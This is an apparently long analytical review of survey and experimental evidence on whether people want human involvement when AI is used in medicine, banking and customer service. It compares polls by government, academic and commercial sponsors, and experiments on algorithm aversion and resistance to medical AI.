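Baumann and colleagues noticed that their Swiss respondents were much gloomier than those in the first British round, and they suggested two possible reasons: the British survey covered more general uses of AI, and it came before the boom in chatbots. Timing now looks like the weaker explanation, because later British results show that adults still saw as much benefit as before in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The wording probably matters more. The Swiss researchers asked whether it was acceptable for an AI system to *make* a diagnosis. The British researchers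 asked about software that assesses a scan, and their list of concerns mentioned doctors who rely on it too heavily, so respondents had reason to assume a doctor would be involved.

### A forced choice between uses

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a regular tracking survey, made people choose between two uses of AI, which is harder than calling both beneficial.

In August 2023, the researchers showed each of 4,225 people five pairs of imaginary AI projects. Each project combined a use, a benefit and a risk. For example, one project might be software that detects cancer from an X-ray faster than the alternatives but makes decisions that are hard to understand, and the other might be software that assesses loan applicants more cheaply but may be biased. Respondents picked the project in each pair where they would rather see AI used. For half the sample, the researchers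 replaced each risk with a safeguard against it, such as an explanation of the decision. They then used a statistical model to estimate from these choices how often people would pick a project with a given feature, where 50% is what chance alone would produce.

| Use of AI | Chosen, with risks shown | Chosen, with safeguards shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detect cancer from an X-ray | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Find people who need help with energy bills | 61.4% | 58.3% |
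| Assess eligibility for welfare benefits | 44.5% | 46.2% |
| Screen CVs for a job | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Mark homework | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Assess the risk of failing to repay a loan | 32.8% | 35.5% |

People preferred almost every other use of AI to loan assessment. But they liked software that finds households in need of help with energy bills, even though it also has to judge people's finances. The obvious difference is that the energy software leads to an offer of money, while a loan assessment may lead to a refusal.

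Of the six safeguards, "a human is always responsible for the decisions made" was the most popular, at 56.8%, followed by making it clear when AI is in use (53.0%) and a right to appeal (51.4%). Support for human responsibility doesn't show that people wanted someone to check each case, because a head of lending can be responsible for thousands of refusals without reading any of them.

A safeguard would not make an unpopular use of AI much more acceptable. The use itself accounted for 63.5% of the influence on people's choices, and the safeguard accounted for 23.8%. If a bank announced that a human was responsible for its lending software, people would probably find the software a little more acceptable, but they would still prefer to see AI used on X-rays.

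### Why people can welcome AI and still want a human

People rate AI highest in medicine and also want the most human control there. Older Britons show this most clearly. Sippy and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over were more positive than younger people about AI that detects cancer risk. Asked in the same survey about decisions by AI in general, this age group most often said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Among all adults, between 31% and 37% chose that answer (NatCen and the Ada Lovelace Institute give different figures from the same data), and 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

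The two views are compatible. The benefit of an AI system depends on how much it improves on what happens now, while the benefit of a human check depends on how many mistakes the system still makes, how many the human would catch, and how much harm those mistakes would do.

Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 tumours, and software working alone finds 90. If a doctor who checks the software's work finds 5 of the 10 tumours it missed, the check is worth having because it may save 5 more people. So Ana can be enthusiastic about the software and still insist that a doctor check its work.

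Suppose that lending software wrongly turns down 10 of every 100 reliable borrowers, and that bank staff wrongly turn down just as many. The software's only benefit to applicants is speed, so Ana gives it a lukewarm rating. If an officer checks the refusals and approves 5 of those 10 borrowers, the check helps as many people as the doctor's did. But a refused borrower can try another bank, while a missed tumour keeps growing, so Ana may well want the check in both cases but want it more for the scan.

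These numbers are invented, and people also want human control for other reasons. But the example shows why a high approval rating for a hospital's software doesn't mean people would accept care without a doctor.

Accuracy also benefits patients more consistently than borrowers. A patient nearly always benefits from a correct diagnosis. A more accurate credit score helps the lender and reliable applicants who would otherwise be refused, but it hurts applicants whom a less accurate system would have wrongly approved. People who aren't sure which group they belong to have little reason to welcome it.

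Trust in the institution may also affect how much human involvement people want. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the next round of the government tracker, run that summer, found that 85% of UK adults trusted the National Health Service to act in their best interest, while 68% trusted banks and other financial institutions to do so. Trust in each was about five percentage points lower among people who rarely go online. The gap between the health service and banks might not exist in a country where patients deal with private insurers.

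### Information, advice, lending and moving money

Loan assessment is only a small part of banking, and the British and Swiss surveys say little about the rest.

Privacy concerns depend partly on whose software a customer is using. If Ana types her salary and debts into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, she gives them to a company that didn't have them. If she asks her bank's assistant about last month's spending, the bank already has the information, so privacy is a weaker reason to dislike the assistant, though she may still dislike it.

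It helps to separate four things that Ana might use AI for at her bank:

- *Information.* She asks when her card payment is due. If she doubts the answer, she can look at her statement.
- *Advice.* She asks whether to pay off the card or build up savings. She makes the decision herself, but she may not be able to tell that the advice is bad.
- *Lending.* The bank decides whether to give her $10,000. She doesn't control the decision and may never see how the bank reached it.
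- *Moving money.* Software pays a bill or switches her savings to another account. A mistake takes effect at once and may be hard to reverse.

A customer who says "I want a human involved" may want a confirmation button for payments and a loan officer for lending decisions. Customers can control payments themselves if the software has to ask them before it sends anything, but for loans they depend on somebody at the bank.

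There is little evidence on advice. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 33% of UK adults had used a general chatbot to search for answers or recommendations at least a few times, but only 8% had used one for guidance on matters such as tax or legal disputes. Tax is close to personal finance, so this suggests that people were much slower to use chatbots for specialised advice than for ordinary questions. They may have distrusted the answers, or had no tax problem that year.

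Regulators have studied how to explain AI decisions more than whether customers want a human involved. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, designed an experiment on how to explain AI's role in credit decisions, with 2,215 people in each group. That is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share of people who reach the correct judgement after reading an explanation. The experiment can test whether customers understand a decision, but customers who understand a refusal may still want a person to reconsider it.

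### Does the sector matter, or what is at stake?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area | Average | Would hand over the entire task | Privacy concern (1–5) |
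|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 3.32 |
| Workplace tasks | 1.96 | 11.1% | 3.09 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% | 3.16 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% | 3.32 |

Finance and physical health differ by 0.12 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Physical and mental health differ by 0.44 points, almost four times as much. The sector therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences. If it did, the two kinds of health care should be close together, with finance further away.

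Opinions on finance were also more divided than the average indicates. More people wanted AI to do an entire financial task than an entire health task, but 18.7% wanted it to do no part of a financial task. Among the nine areas, only mental health had a higher refusal rate.

The British scores also vary within health care. AI that assesses cancer risk from scans scored 1.34, but robots that help care for patients scored −0.07 and mental health chatbots −0.56. AI loan assessment scored between cancer risk assessment and the care robots.

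The evidence that stakes affect how much human involvement people want is less clear. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. After controlling for other factors, neither answer predicted how much people wanted to delegate to AI, and neither did concern about privacy. People who trusted the AI more did want to delegate more, by about half a point for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale.

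Stakes may matter more than this result suggests, because the analysis compared only people with equal trust, which may have removed the effect of stakes. Suppose Ana doesn't trust AI to manage her medicines because a mistake could put her in hospital, so she keeps the task herself. The stakes led to her decision by lowering her trust, but a comparison of people with equal trust would find that stakes make no difference. The analysis also compared tasks only within each area of life, so it left out any difference in stakes between areas such as mental health and travel. And a task can matter a great deal to someone's identity without being dangerous to get wrong, such as keeping a journal, which was one of the mental health tasks.

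The study has other limits as a comparison of banking and health care. Everyone in it had used AI, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The financial tasks included budgeting, cancelling subscriptions and monitoring a credit score. None involved a bank deciding on a loan or software making payments, so finance may look safer in this study than it would at a bank. On average, fewer than 60 people judged each task, too few to compare symptom-checking with budgeting.

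The people in the study were also mostly delegating their own chores, which they would often otherwise do themselves. When an open question asked how the AI should do the task, people explicitly asked to keep a review, a veto or the final say in only 8.8% of usable answers. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers emphasise this wish for AI that works alone up to a point, but few people expressed it without being prompted. Far more answers (66.2%) were requests for help or suggestions, which implicitly leave the human in charge. People who wanted no AI at all were not shown the question.

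The Swiss survey gives the best reason to doubt that demand for human involvement depends only on the stakes. Respondents were more willing to accept AI in medical diagnosis than in choosing whom to interview for a job, even though a wrong diagnosis can kill. Stakes could still explain some of the results, since people wanted more control over ending therapy than over setting a premium. But hiring and lending both involve judging a person from a file, and the most common British complaint about loan software was that it would miss individual circumstances. A bank that assumes its customers will accept less human involvement than patients do, because only money is at risk, could therefore be wrong about loans even if it is right about payment reminders.

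## Do customers want a human agent, or only the chance to reach one?

Most customers say they would rather deal with a human agent than with software. An even larger majority want to be able to reach a human agent, including many who are happy to start with the software. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm for managers, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, some of whom were buying for a business. Half said their interactions are easier when a company uses generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, and 87% said it is essential that such a company let them reach a human agent. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the customers surveyed must have said both.

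Gartner also asked people who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds. Their most common answer was being able to switch to a human agent.

In an earlier Gartner poll, from December 2023, 64% of 5,728 customers said they would prefer that companies didn't use AI in customer service (Gartner, 2024). Their top worry was that it would get harder to reach a person, followed by job losses and wrong answers. The two polls can't show whether opinion has softened, because the earlier question was about whether companies should use AI and the later one was about what they should offer alongside it. Someone who dislikes AI in customer service could easily have agreed with both.

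### A plain choice between a human and AI

When pollsters ask people to choose between a human and AI, large majorities choose the human. SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026* reports that 79% of 2,017 US adults preferred a human and 8% preferred AI. The company surveyed them through an opt-in panel in December 2025. Gareiss, who runs the research firm Metrigy, reports that 84.7% of 503 consumers preferred a human.

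SurveyMonkey says 79% of people "strongly" prefer a human. But it also reports the preference as 70% among women and 60% among men, and the total can't be higher than both. The lower figures probably count only people with a strong preference, while the 79% also includes those with a milder one.

SurveyMonkey's question may also have included a condition. The company gives the age breakdown "assuming equivalent speed and service quality", with support for AI ranging from 14% in Generation Z to 4% among baby boomers. If all respondents heard that condition, the 79% is a stronger result than it looks, because they wanted a human even when AI was just as fast and good. A larger survey by SurveyMonkey and the software company HubSpot did state such a condition. Four in five of the 15,000 consumers surveyed preferred a human even if the outcome and the wait were the same, according to the trade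 news site CX Dive.

The majority favoring a person is much smaller when the question describes both options favorably. For *Consumer Perspectives on Contact Center Agents and Soft Skills* (2026), Execs In The Know, an association of customer service managers, asked people to choose between "a friendly, well-trained live person" and "an effective, easy-to-use AI-powered virtual assistant". People preferred the person by 52% to 48% for simple issues and by 58% to 42% for complex ones. Without such a description, people who hear "AI" may picture the worst chatbot they have used.

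However, this survey is weak evidence. It dates from November 2024 and had only about 300 respondents per question. The report also prints the same examples, updating an account and paying a bill, in the questions on simple and complex issues. This may be a typing error, but if respondents saw it, the word "complex" alone shifted their answers by six points. Some answers also contradict each other, since 68% said human agents were better than AI and 53% said AI was better than human agents. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both statements, which suggests that some respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

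### When software is sure to solve the problem

Verint, which sells software that automates customer service, surveyed 5,000 members of a US online panel in January and February 2026. Ballard, in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*, reports for the company that 61% preferred a human agent. Of those people, 69% would switch to automated self-service if it could fully resolve their issue. The share of all customers who would hold out for a human is therefore

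61% × (100% − 69%) = 61% × 31% ≈ 19%

This calculation assumes that the 69% refers only to people who preferred a human. Ballard says so, but Verint's press release could mean 69% of all customers, in which case as many as 31% might hold out. It also assumes that the other 39%, who already preferred automation, would stay with it, and it counts everyone who didn't agree to switch as a holdout.

Most of the people who prefer a human and would not switch must be 55 or older. Among adults under 35, 41% preferred a human and 93% of those would switch, which leaves about 3% of the age group who would not. Among 35-to-54-year-olds who preferred a human, 88% would switch, so at most 12% of that age group would not.

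Other pollsters who promised a solution got very different results. One of them, Lorikeet, sells AI customer service software and surveyed 2,015 people in July 2026 for *The Support Exception* (2026). The table paraphrases each question.

| Poll | Question | Still want a human |
|---|---|---|
| Metrigy | Which would you prefer if you were sure of a solution? | 80.1% |
| HubSpot and SurveyMonkey | Would you prefer a human if the outcome and wait were the same? | About 80% |
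| Verint | If you prefer a human, would you switch if automation fully solved your problem? | About 19% |
| Lorikeet | If AI solved your problem correctly and quickly, would you still want a human? | 9.5% |

In Metrigy's survey, the promise of a solution lowered the share who preferred a human by only 4.6 points, a net change of about 23 people. Verint's software sells better if the promise matters a great deal, but its much lower figure could still be right, because Verint asked what people would *accept*, while Metrigy and HubSpot asked what they would *prefer*. Lorikeet asked about a problem that AI had already solved, which left nothing for a human to do.

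Suppose Ana's bank charges her twice for the same purchase. She might prefer to explain this to a human, agree to use a chatbot that is certain to refund her, and not want to talk to anyone once the money arrives. She would count as wanting a human in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. Lorikeet's survey probably also missed many of the people who most dislike automation, since about 95% of its respondents had used AI support in the previous three months.

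Real companies can't promise that their software will solve every problem. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with a company. Chatbots had resolved between 34% and 42% of requests, and human agents between 79% and 87%. Newer software may do better, but AnswerConnect's *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026) reports that 34% of people say AI support tools rarely or never resolve their problem. AnswerConnect sells human answering services, so it benefits from that finding.

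### When a human means a wait

In April 2026, Lorikeet surveyed 1,083 people in the United States and seven European countries for its report *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026). When asked whether they preferred human or AI support, 68% chose a human and 7% chose AI. When the choice was between waiting 15 minutes for a human and getting help from AI immediately, 44% chose AI.

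Lorikeet's figures support a milder conclusion than its claim that the preference for humans "doesn't hold up" when people face a trade-off. It says that 24 points of the increase came from people who had preferred a human, so about 44% of respondents would still have chosen the human. The result was roughly a tie, even though the human came with a 15-minute wait and the AI with none. Lorikeet also calls the second answer an "actual choice", but nobody in the survey actually waited, so both answers are stated preferences.

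The 7% might also have been higher for everyday requests, such as a question about opening hours. Lorikeet's *Don't stop at 7%* says the first question asked who should handle a problem "when something goes wrong".

In Lorikeet's survey, 16% of respondents said they would wait for a human however long it took, as did 23% in a poll by Resonate CX, a customer feedback company. Both figures are close to the 19% from Verint's survey, though the questions differ. Perhaps one online customer in five would insist on a human even to their own disadvantage. In the Resonate CX poll, half would switch to AI after five minutes. All three companies sell technology to customer service departments, and at least Verint and Lorikeet have a reason to prefer a low number of people who insist on a human.

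Most people seem willing to wait longer for a human, up to a point. *Inside the Conversational AI Revolution*, a report from Twilio, which sells communications software, found that consumers would wait up to 8.5 minutes for a person and 4.3 minutes for AI. Verint's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Report* found that 78% would give up their preferred channel for a faster solution. But 42% said access to a human agent matters more to them than speed when they use automated service.

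In online experiments by Kagan and colleagues, participants chose between queueing for a human agent who would certainly solve the problem and starting immediately with a chatbot that might fail and send them to the queue. They had to sit through some of the waits they chose.

Suppose the queue takes 20 seconds and the human agent takes another 20, for a total of 40. The chatbot takes 20 seconds and fails half the time, and each failure adds 40 seconds for the queue and the human agent. On average, the chatbot route also takes

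20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds

Someone who cared only about average time would have no preference between these two options and would choose the chatbot whenever it was faster on average, but participants chose it much less often than this would predict. They also avoided the two-stage option when the descriptions didn't mention humans or chatbots, so they disliked the uncertainty and the possible transfer regardless of who served them. In two preliminary tests where the human and the chatbot worked the same way and were equally reliable, about half of the participants chose each.

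The preference for humans in polls may therefore partly reflect a wish to explain a problem only once, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the waits were longer, telling participants that the first stage was a chatbot put them off further. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers even when they work as well as humans* (2023) also describes experiments in which people's preconceptions about bots affected their satisfaction with the service, although a bot that was far faster than a human overcame that bias.

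### Health care and finance: two sponsors with opposite interests

AnswerConnect sells businesses a phone answering service staffed by people, and Lorikeet sells them AI to use instead. Both have published surveys that favor their own products.

| | Lorikeet, April 2026 | AnswerConnect, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,083 people in eight countries | 6,000 people in the US, UK and Canada |
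| Source of respondents | Prolific | OnePoll |
| Situation | Something has gone wrong | Contacting a business |
| Prefer a human | 68% | 83% |
| Prefer AI | 7% | 7% |
| Neither | 25% | About 10% |

The figure for people who prefer a human comes from AnswerConnect (2025), and the figure for those who prefer AI comes from Customer Service Manager, a trade website. In Lorikeet's survey 68% preferred a human, compared with 83% in AnswerConnect's. Almost all of this 15-point gap comes from people who didn't pick a side. Among those who did, 91% chose a human in Lorikeet's survey (68 out of 75) and 92% in AnswerConnect's (83 out of 90). Lorikeet may have made it easier to choose "no preference", or its respondents, who do online tasks through Prolific, may care less about who helps them.

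In AnswerConnect's October survey, 89% said they would rather speak to a real person than to AI about health care. The figure rose to 90% in May 2026, too small a change to mean much. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025), which appears to use the same October survey, shows that the question was about "contacting" several types of business, so a respondent might have imagined booking a check-up or asking about a frightening test result.

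Lorikeet asked about more specific situations, and whether people would be fine with AI support in each:

- resetting a password: 71%
- a refund on a cancelled order: 53%
- checking insurance coverage: 45%
- side effects of medication: 42%
- loan or repayment options: 38%
- disputing a charge: 29%

These figures are consistent with AnswerConnect's. If the 89% and the 42% for medication both applied to the same population, at least 31% would be fine with AI and still prefer a human. Lorikeet's list also shows no clear divide between health care and finance. People were about as willing to ask AI about side effects as about a loan, and a disputed charge worried them more than either. In SurveyMonkey's survey, 69% were uncomfortable using AI for medical advice and 68% for investment advice.

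Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) suggests that Lorikeet's figures for individual tasks are reasonable. NORC at the University of Chicago questioned a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults for the consumer organisation. Only 35% said they would be comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing issue, which is between Lorikeet's figures for a disputed charge and a refund. Among people who had encountered a financial company's chatbot, 36% felt positive about the experience and 42% felt negative.

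Lorikeet's strongest claim is about sensitive topics, such as money, health and security. When sharing sensitive information, 39% of its respondents preferred a human, 21% preferred AI and 40% had no preference. Lorikeet adds the last two groups and says that 61% "will share sensitive information with AI over a human". But people with no preference haven't chosen AI, and almost twice as many preferred a human as preferred AI.

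Still, the 39% who wanted a human for sensitive topics is far below the 68% who wanted one in general. Embarrassment may explain some of the gap. UX Psychology's *Do users prefer chatbots over humans* summarises a 2024 study by Jin, Walker and Reczek, who found that people buying embarrassing products could respond better to a clearly identified chatbot than to a human. But Lorikeet's question covered only the sharing of information, and a patient who would rather tell software than a receptionist about a rash might still want a doctor to decide what to do about it.

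ServiceForge exaggerates in the other direction. In its survey, 29% said they would hang up on AI and 33% said they would stay on the line, yet it says that one in three would hang up and that businesses lose "every third job" as a result. Answers about a hypothetical call also can't show how many jobs a business loses.

Despite their sponsors' interests, the AnswerConnect and Lorikeet surveys both found that very few people prefer AI outright. Their figure of 7% is close to SurveyMonkey's 8%. Metrigy's is somewhat higher, at 13%, according to Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*. Both sponsored surveys also suggest that people care more about results than speed or friendliness. In AnswerConnect's 2026 survey, 71% said that resolving the issue matters most and 36% said the same of speed. In Lorikeet's, 58% agreed that they don't care who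 helps them as long as someone solves the problem.

### A human always, a human for problems, or a way out

About 80% of customers would choose a human agent over equally good AI if the choice had no downside. The share who insist on a human falls to around 20% when they would have to wait or give up a guaranteed solution.

The evidence that people want a human when something goes wrong is stronger. Lorikeet's figures fall from 71% for a password reset to 29% for a disputed charge. SurveyMonkey found that 85% want a human for a financial or billing dispute, while 5% want AI. Hospitality Net's *Ten AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026 That Will Shape Your CX Strategy* reports that 49% of US customers are more comfortable with AI support, but 68% prefer a human agent when problems arise.

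Surveys differ on whether people would try an AI again after it fails. Lorikeet found an almost even split, with 47.3% ready to try the AI again and 48.1% asking for a human. Gartner (2026) reported in September that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Lorikeet asked about a failed first attempt, which may only mean having to rephrase a question, whereas a "negative experience" sounds worse and may include being unable to reach anyone.

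The evidence best supports the claim that people want a guaranteed way to reach a human. Gartner's 87% is one of several similar results. SurveyMonkey cites a Twilio survey in which 78% said it was important to be able to switch from AI to a human agent. It also cites a survey by Kinsta, a web hosting company, in which 89% said companies should always offer the option of speaking to a human. EMARKETER's *Consumers want fast customer service, still value human connection over AI chatbots* reports that in a survey by Five9, which sells call centre software, 73% of US consumers were open to AI as long as they could escalate to a human.

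Despite its faults, the Execs In The Know survey covered both preference and access. For complex issues, 42% would choose the AI assistant, but 81% said access to a human agent was important. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% would choose AI and also consider access to a human important, which is more than half of those who chose AI.

Researchers with no commercial interest have found similar support. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports on a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, in which 79% wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medical and mental health care. The researchers were surprised that daily users of AI also wanted regulation.

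Even people who usually prefer software have reason to want the chance to reach a human agent, because they can't tell in advance whether the software can solve their problem. They may also value the option without using it. Kinch's *When Self-Service Backfires* describes experiments in which few anxious customers contacted the human on offer, but the offer itself increased their trust in the company.

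The surveys are much less clear about what people would give up for the option to reach a human, because few of these questions, as reported, mentioned a trade-off. Kinsta did ask about price, and 42% said they would pay extra to reach a human. More than twice as many think companies should always offer that option.

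## Why do people want humans where health and money are at stake?

Surveys can show that people want to be able to reach a human, but not reliably why, because people often don't know the reasons for their own preferences. Experiments are better for this because researchers can change one detail, such as whether a diagnosis comes from a doctor or a computer, and see whether people's choices change. Only a minority of research on attitudes to AI uses this method. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the studies they reviewed relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

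### Do people dislike algorithms in general?

If people disliked algorithms everywhere, their demand for humans in health care and banking would need no separate explanation. Researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) did much to popularize the term.

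In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then had to bet on either the model or themselves for ten more predictions, earning $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth.

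Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 by relying on their own. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, apparently because they had seen its mistakes. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who skipped the practice stage and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

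Across five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Four of the experiments also included a group that saw none of the model's predictions. In all four, even people who had seen the model do better were less likely than this group to bet on it, although in one the difference could be due to chance.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that most participants with no information about the model's performance chose to use it. Participants turned against it after seeing it fail. Many bank customers who have used a chatbot have also seen it fail.

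Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference when people had not seen any mistakes. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Half heard that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

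weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% of the way when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would have gone up by 9 pounds on the algorithm's advice and 6 pounds on the human advice. Further experiments, on song charts and romantic attraction, gave similar results. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected people to favor the human advice.

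The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The more serious limit for medicine is that the human advice came from a crowd of strangers, while a patient would be comparing the software with a trained doctor. These experiments don't show that people would prefer software to a doctor.

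How much people rely on algorithms also depends on the task. In four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, meaning open to interpretation or dependent on intuition. One field study used four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. Castelo's (2019) summary for marketers reports that 2.1% responded to the human adviser for dating and 0.5% to the algorithm, while the figures for finance were 1.8% and 1.6%.

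Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed. Still, the near tie for finance is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want a human simply because money is involved. Financial advice can look like arithmetic, but a loan decision may not, because it involves a judgement about the applicant.

### Do the older findings hold for chatbots?

The algorithms in those experiments produced numbers or recommendations, whereas generative AI writes whole answers. People seem to like these answers but to be less pleased when they learn that AI wrote them.

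Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written either by human professionals or by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers labelled each text as human or AI, and some labels were deliberately false. Participants trusted the AI-written texts more than the human-written ones. But they trusted a text more when it was labelled as human, regardless of who had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results.

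Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons people may avoid algorithms: they may think algorithms are less capable, or they may dislike choosing one however capable it is. In a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan made public in advance, participants judged answers to economic questions and were given varying information about the answers' source. They did not systematically favor human answers.

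These results conflict less than they seem to. An answer about economics has no consequences for the person judging it, while someone reading about symptoms may be thinking of their own. People can also trust AI too much. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes experiments in which participants read medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3, an older language model. Four physicians had already sorted the AI's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. A general distrust of machines would not lead people to overtrust inaccurate medical advice.

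People who have watched a chatbot fail may still be averse to algorithms. But a general dislike of algorithms can't explain why people want humans more in some parts of health care and banking than in others. The remaining explanations are about what people think a human adds.

### Large and irreversible mistakes

The simplest explanation is that mistakes about health and money can do great harm, and some can't be undone. If a chatbot gives Ana the wrong closing time for her bank branch, she can call a human agent afterwards and lose very little. But if software stops her medication by mistake, a correction the next week may come too late, so she needs someone to check the decision before it takes effect. If this explanation is right, people will want human review of irreversible decisions and will settle for being able to reach a human afterwards for other decisions.

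High stakes alone are a reason to prefer whichever makes fewer mistakes, whether that is a human, such as a doctor, or software. The greater the danger, the more firmly people should insist on the one they believe is more accurate.

Experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, allow a rough test. Participants compared two medical providers and learned how well each had performed in the past. One was always human, and the other was either human or an AI. They marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 favored the second provider. When the human and the AI had equal records, people preferred the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the cases in which the AI had the better record:

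| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages favor the AI. From screening to surgery, the scores fall in the right-hand column but rise in the left-hand one, which is not what we would expect if danger alone made people want a human. The comparison is loose, because the surgery question gave complication rates instead of accuracy rates and the three services differ in more than danger. Sun and colleagues also found no difference in trust between information about general health, symptoms and treatments, though reading about a treatment is much less risky than having one.

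*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an American survey experiment, gives further evidence that accuracy matters. Respondents imagined choosing between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 52.9% chose the doctor. When their own physician told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing the AI rose by 48%. That increase would raise a share of 42% to about 52%, so close to half of the people told this still chose the doctor.

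Respondents may not have believed that the software was accurate. A hospital's claim that its software is accurate on average also doesn't guarantee that it will be right about the next patient. In the Swiss survey, hardly anyone accepted fully automated decisions about ending therapy, but that decision is moral as well as dangerous, so the result can't show whether people were reacting to the moral question or the danger.

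### Being treated as an average case

Patients may doubt that a machine's good record applies to them. Longoni and colleagues call this worry "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine is less able than a human to account for one's particular characteristics and circumstances.

Resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it. The result for somebody else's care suggests that participants didn't simply think the software was bad at medicine, because then they should have objected to it for other people too.

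*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* extends the idea beyond medicine, to AI that rates a person's moral character. People expected AI to be less accurate for unusual moral profiles, and they underestimated how common their own profile was, so they concluded that AI would misjudge them. At least part of this worry therefore rests on a mistaken belief about how unusual they are.

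The worry can also be reasonable. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) describes online discussions with 42 American patients, one of whom wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests". Software tested mainly on white men may well do worse for a Black woman, and she can ask about that without exaggerating how unique she is.

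Borrowers have an even better reason. Suppose Ana missed two card payments while she was in hospital. If the bank's software uses only the missed payments, it overlooks her hospital stay. The British complaint that loan software would miss individual circumstances may therefore be accurate for some systems. A human officer who has only the same information and no time to call Ana would also overlook her hospital stay.

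In Longoni and colleagues' experiments on uniqueness neglect, the effect of accuracy was two to three times as large as the effect of whether the second provider was human. Pezzo and Beckstead objected that Longoni and colleagues had described people as resistant to medical AI even when it performed better, although the data from those experiments showed people choosing the better AI. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that patients weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

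The two sides disagree mostly about emphasis. People preferred a better AI to a worse human, but by less than they preferred a better human to a worse one. People are less willing to choose an AI because it is a machine, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can make up for this.

### The illusion of understanding a human's decision

Patients can't see how a radiologist reaches a result, and few ask, yet people often object that algorithms are "black boxes" because nobody can see how they reach theirs. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people overestimate how well they understand human doctors, and that this illusion makes algorithms seem stranger by comparison.

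The test uses a method from earlier research on everyday objects. In one experiment, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer from a scan. They then had to explain the process step by step and rate their understanding again. People who find they can't explain something usually lower their rating, and the size of the drop shows how much they had overestimated their understanding.

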